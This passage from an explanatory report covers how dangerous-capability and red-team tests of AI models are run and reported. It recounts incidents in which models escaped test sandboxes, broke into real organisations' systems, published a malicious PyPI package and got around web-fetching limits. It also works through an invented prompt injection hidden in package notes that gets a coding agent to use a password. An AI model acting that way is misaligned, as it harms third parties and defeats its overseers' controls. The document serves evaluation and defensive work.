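Standards for reporting dangerous-capability tests are also new. One, STREAM, appeared in August 2025 and covers chemical and biological evaluations. It lists what a developer should disclose, such as how the test was scored, what testers did to bring out the model's full ability, and how human experts performed on the same questions. Developers still choose the tests, and the standard is voluntary.

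Much of this information was missing at the end of 2025, when Brundage and colleagues reviewed current practice. System cards often left out the methods, and some mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. Most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access.

CSET suggests two ways to make red teamers' results easier to compare. In every test, red teamers could also attack a version of the model without safeguards, which would show how much the safeguards add. They could also measure how much they have to change a prompt to get past the safeguards of each new version.

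### Tests that reached real systems

In a hacking evaluation, the model under test plays the attacker, so the evaluator has to control the model as well as observe it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used an unknown software flaw to escape a sealed test environment. The models then broke into Hugging Face's servers to get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

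Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A later search found a fourth incident.

In each case, Claude's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional company's computers. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but it did because someone had misconfigured the environment. The prompts didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. In four runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another run, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public Python package repository, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The two organisations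 that Anthropic initially reached hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic initially described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude had written that it thought everything was simulated. In September, Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote. Its researchers had rerun the PyPI attack with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

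A human penetration tester would have had rules of engagement. Claude had none, and Anthropic had relied largely on one barrier, the configuration of the environment, as the company admits in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to do the following:

- Cut the test environment off from the internet by default, and check this before each evaluation.
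- Ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test begins.
- Make sure the task has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target may look for another one.
- State in the prompt what the model may and may not touch, as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") and not as a claim about the environment.
- Run a live monitor that ends the test if the model leaves the permitted scope.

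The barriers probably matter more than the wording. In a simulated version of the PyPI task, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, and two newer models were in about 30%. Monitors also differ in what can mislead them. One that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the PyPI attack, because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. That argument couldn't affect a program that compares network connections with a list of permitted addresses.

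A sealed environment is less realistic, however, and some evaluators want to see what a model does online. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of behaviour this serious. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one to its tests.

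Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, some of them on US government websites. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the effects were minimal. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

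### A combined test of a coding agent

The following example and its figures are invented. A company sells a coding agent, an AI model that edits a customer's program and runs commands on the customer's computers. The agent may change files in one project, run that project's tests and download packages from one approved site. It may not use passwords it comes across, contact other machines or change its own permissions. The company wants to claim that the agent stays within these permissions.

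Patel points out that a Common Criteria requirement is a list that an evaluator can check item by item, and that nobody is sure what to put on the list for a machine-learning component. A claim about permissions avoids much of this difficulty, because software outside the model can record every file, command and connection the model uses and compare them with what the customer allowed. CSET similarly suggests restricting a model to a short list of permitted actions instead of trying to list everything it must not do.

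| Step | What is fixed and what is open | Precedent in computer security |
|---|---|---|
| State the version, settings, tools, claim and pass mark | All fixed | The security target and evaluated configuration under the Common Criteria |
| Run ordinary tasks | Tasks and scoring fixed | Conformance tests from a protection profile |
| Hire outside testers | Hours and access fixed, attacks open | France's CSPN certificate |
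| Repeat each discovery on fresh trials | Number of trials fixed | Triage of bug bounty reports |
| Add hidden variants to the fixed tests | Scoring fixed, variants renewed | The smartcard industry's confidential attack list |
| Offer a bounty after release | Scope fixed, attacks open | The Chrome and Firefox bounties |
| Retest after certain changes | Triggers fixed | Recertification in the Ware report, and PCI DSS |
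| Publish effort along with results | Contents fixed | Karger and Schell's record of hours spent on Multics |

The company first writes a falsifiable claim that version 4.1 of the agent, with default settings and a stated set of tools, will overstep its permissions in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary tasks. The company then picks tasks at random from those its customers have agreed to share and runs the agent on an isolated copy of each project. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs in which the agent never oversteps its permissions would support the claim with 95% confidence.

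This pass mark is strict. An agent that oversteps once in 10,000 tasks, ten times better than the claim, would still fail 26% of the time. The company could instead plan 4,750 runs and allow one failure. That gives the same confidence, but the same agent would fail only 8% of the time.

The company has to choose between these plans before it starts. Otherwise it might do 3,000 runs, see one failure and then extend the test to 4,750 runs, which would give it two chances to pass. An agent with a true overstepping rate of 1 in 1,000 tasks would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

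Ordinary tasks give little information about attacks, so the company also hires two outside teams for 25 person-days each, or 400 hours in total. The teams get the source code of the permission system and a version of the agent without its filters. They can try any attack inside a sealed network, with a live monitor. The company commits in advance to delaying the release if any attack gets the agent to use a password more than once in 100 tries.

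One tester hides an instruction in the notes that come with a software package. It tells the agent that the project's tests need a password from a certain file. The agent reads the notes and uses the password in two of 20 tries.

The tester may just have been lucky. If the agent oversteps once in 1,000 tasks regardless of what it reads, a tester who tries 500 useless tricks once each has a 39% chance of at least one apparent success. The company therefore runs the attack 200 more times, on projects the tester hasn't used. The agent uses the password in 14 of these runs, so the attack works, probably between 4% and 11% of the time. The company leaves the first 20 tries out of this estimate because the tester might not have reported the attack if fewer of them had succeeded.

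A repair for this one attack might not stop similar ones. The outside team writes 600 variants, which use different wording or put the instruction in an error message, a bug report or a comment in the code. It gives the developer a random 300 and keeps the rest hidden. After retraining, the agent fails on none of the known variants but on nine of the hidden ones. If the repair worked equally well on both sets, all nine failures would be in the hidden set only about once in 500 times. The developer has therefore probably trained the agent, at least in part, to pass the test.

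The company repairs the agent again, has the team test it on new hidden variants, and releases it with a bug bounty. Bug hunters get test accounts with fictional projects and a program that replays each attack to see whether it works. These automatic checks should spare the company some of the triage that wore out curl's maintainers.

Later changes to the agent need different amounts of retesting. After changing a filter, the company reruns only the fixed tests. After adding new model weights, a new tool or wider permissions, it also hires the outside teams again. It does the same if someone finds a new kind of attack on another company's agent, and after six months regardless.

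Customers can change the agent's settings too. Patel suggests giving network devices a command that reports whether they still have the configuration that the laboratory evaluated. With a similar command, a customer who had given the agent an extra tool could find out that the published results no longer applied.

The company's report might include the following:

| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
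| Ordinary tasks | 4,750 runs | One failure, so the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 |
| Outside teams | 400 hours, with source code and filters off | 11 suspected attacks, of which 4 worked on fresh trials |
| New hidden variants, after the second repair | 300 runs | No failures, so the rate for similar variants is probably below 1% |
| First 90 days of the bounty | 140 hunters, who reported 2,600 hours | 3 confirmed attacks |

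The company would have to run the ordinary tasks, the hidden variants and any repeated attacks on the final version, or say which version each result describes. The first row also depends on the agent not having recognised the sealed projects as tests and behaved better as a result. The company can check this by comparing the failure rate with records from real use.

### Cost, secrecy and training to the test

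At an assumed $300 an hour, the two outside teams would cost $120,000. A leading AI developer can easily afford this, but a small company might earn less than that from its agent. Brundage and colleagues accept that lower assurance is reasonable when a mistaken audit would do less harm.

Delays may be harder to accept than the cost, as they were under the Orange Book. In the example, small changes need only the automated tests, which avoids most of the delay. A new model would still have to wait several weeks for the outside teams, or go on sale with its predecessor's results.

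A public report also shouldn't teach readers how to get weapons advice from a model. Brundage and colleagues recommend publishing a redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators. The testers' hours, level of access and success rates are seldom dangerous to disclose, so a developer can usually publish them and withhold the prompts. Readers then have to trust whoever decided what to remove.

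Hidden variants make it harder to train a model to pass a test, but they become less effective with use. Whenever the developer learns which variants the agent failed and retrains it, the developer also learns something about the others, so the outside team has to keep writing new ones. The team may also keep reusing the same few ideas. A bounty helps because bounty hunters don't work from the team's list.

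### Evaluators' independence

Developers usually choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them, much as vendors do under the Common Criteria. METR has avoided part of this problem by not accepting money from AI companies, although it uses a lot of free access to their models. It still needs a developer's permission to see confidential evidence, and the terms of access have varied.

| METR's work in 2026 | Access | Developer's control over publication |
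|---|---|---|
| First Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and confidential evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Could approve which confidential evidence appeared, but had no editorial control |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | Six days on site at OpenAI | Could redact non-public information |
| October review of Anthropic's report on misalignment | Anthropic's internal report only | Could redact or block the review |
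| November assessment of AI research at Anthropic | Extensive non-public data | Could redact, but METR could say when this mattered |

METR's own summary gives the terms for the first report. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, gives the terms for the OpenAI investigation, which METR did without payment from OpenAI.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic removed nothing from the October review and that METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks. A right to block publication is still a problem, because readers may never hear about a blocked review. If companies block only unfavourable reviews, the published ones will be more favourable on average than the full set.

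METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that in November Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers still can't check the conclusions themselves, but because of this disclosure they know that they are relying on METR's judgement.

METR has also used its access to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But unlike Anthropic, it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

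An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, and their letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

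ABC News reports that OpenAI gave no more specific reason, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has secrets to protect, and bringing in an evaluator doesn't entitle every employee to share everything. But the three also said they feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, future evaluators will probably learn less from OpenAI's staff.

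Developers could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation starts, what employees may tell the evaluator and how. Anthropic's agreement with METR over the hacking incidents allows its employees to share confidential information.

Brundage and colleagues propose several broader safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a job at an AI company. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, and at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. A new body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

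Governments already had that last power over Common Criteria laboratories and apparently never used it. Having someone other than the developer pay the evaluator would probably do more, but METR's experience suggests it wouldn't be enough. A developer that doesn't pay its evaluator can still decide what the evaluator sees and whether to invite it back.
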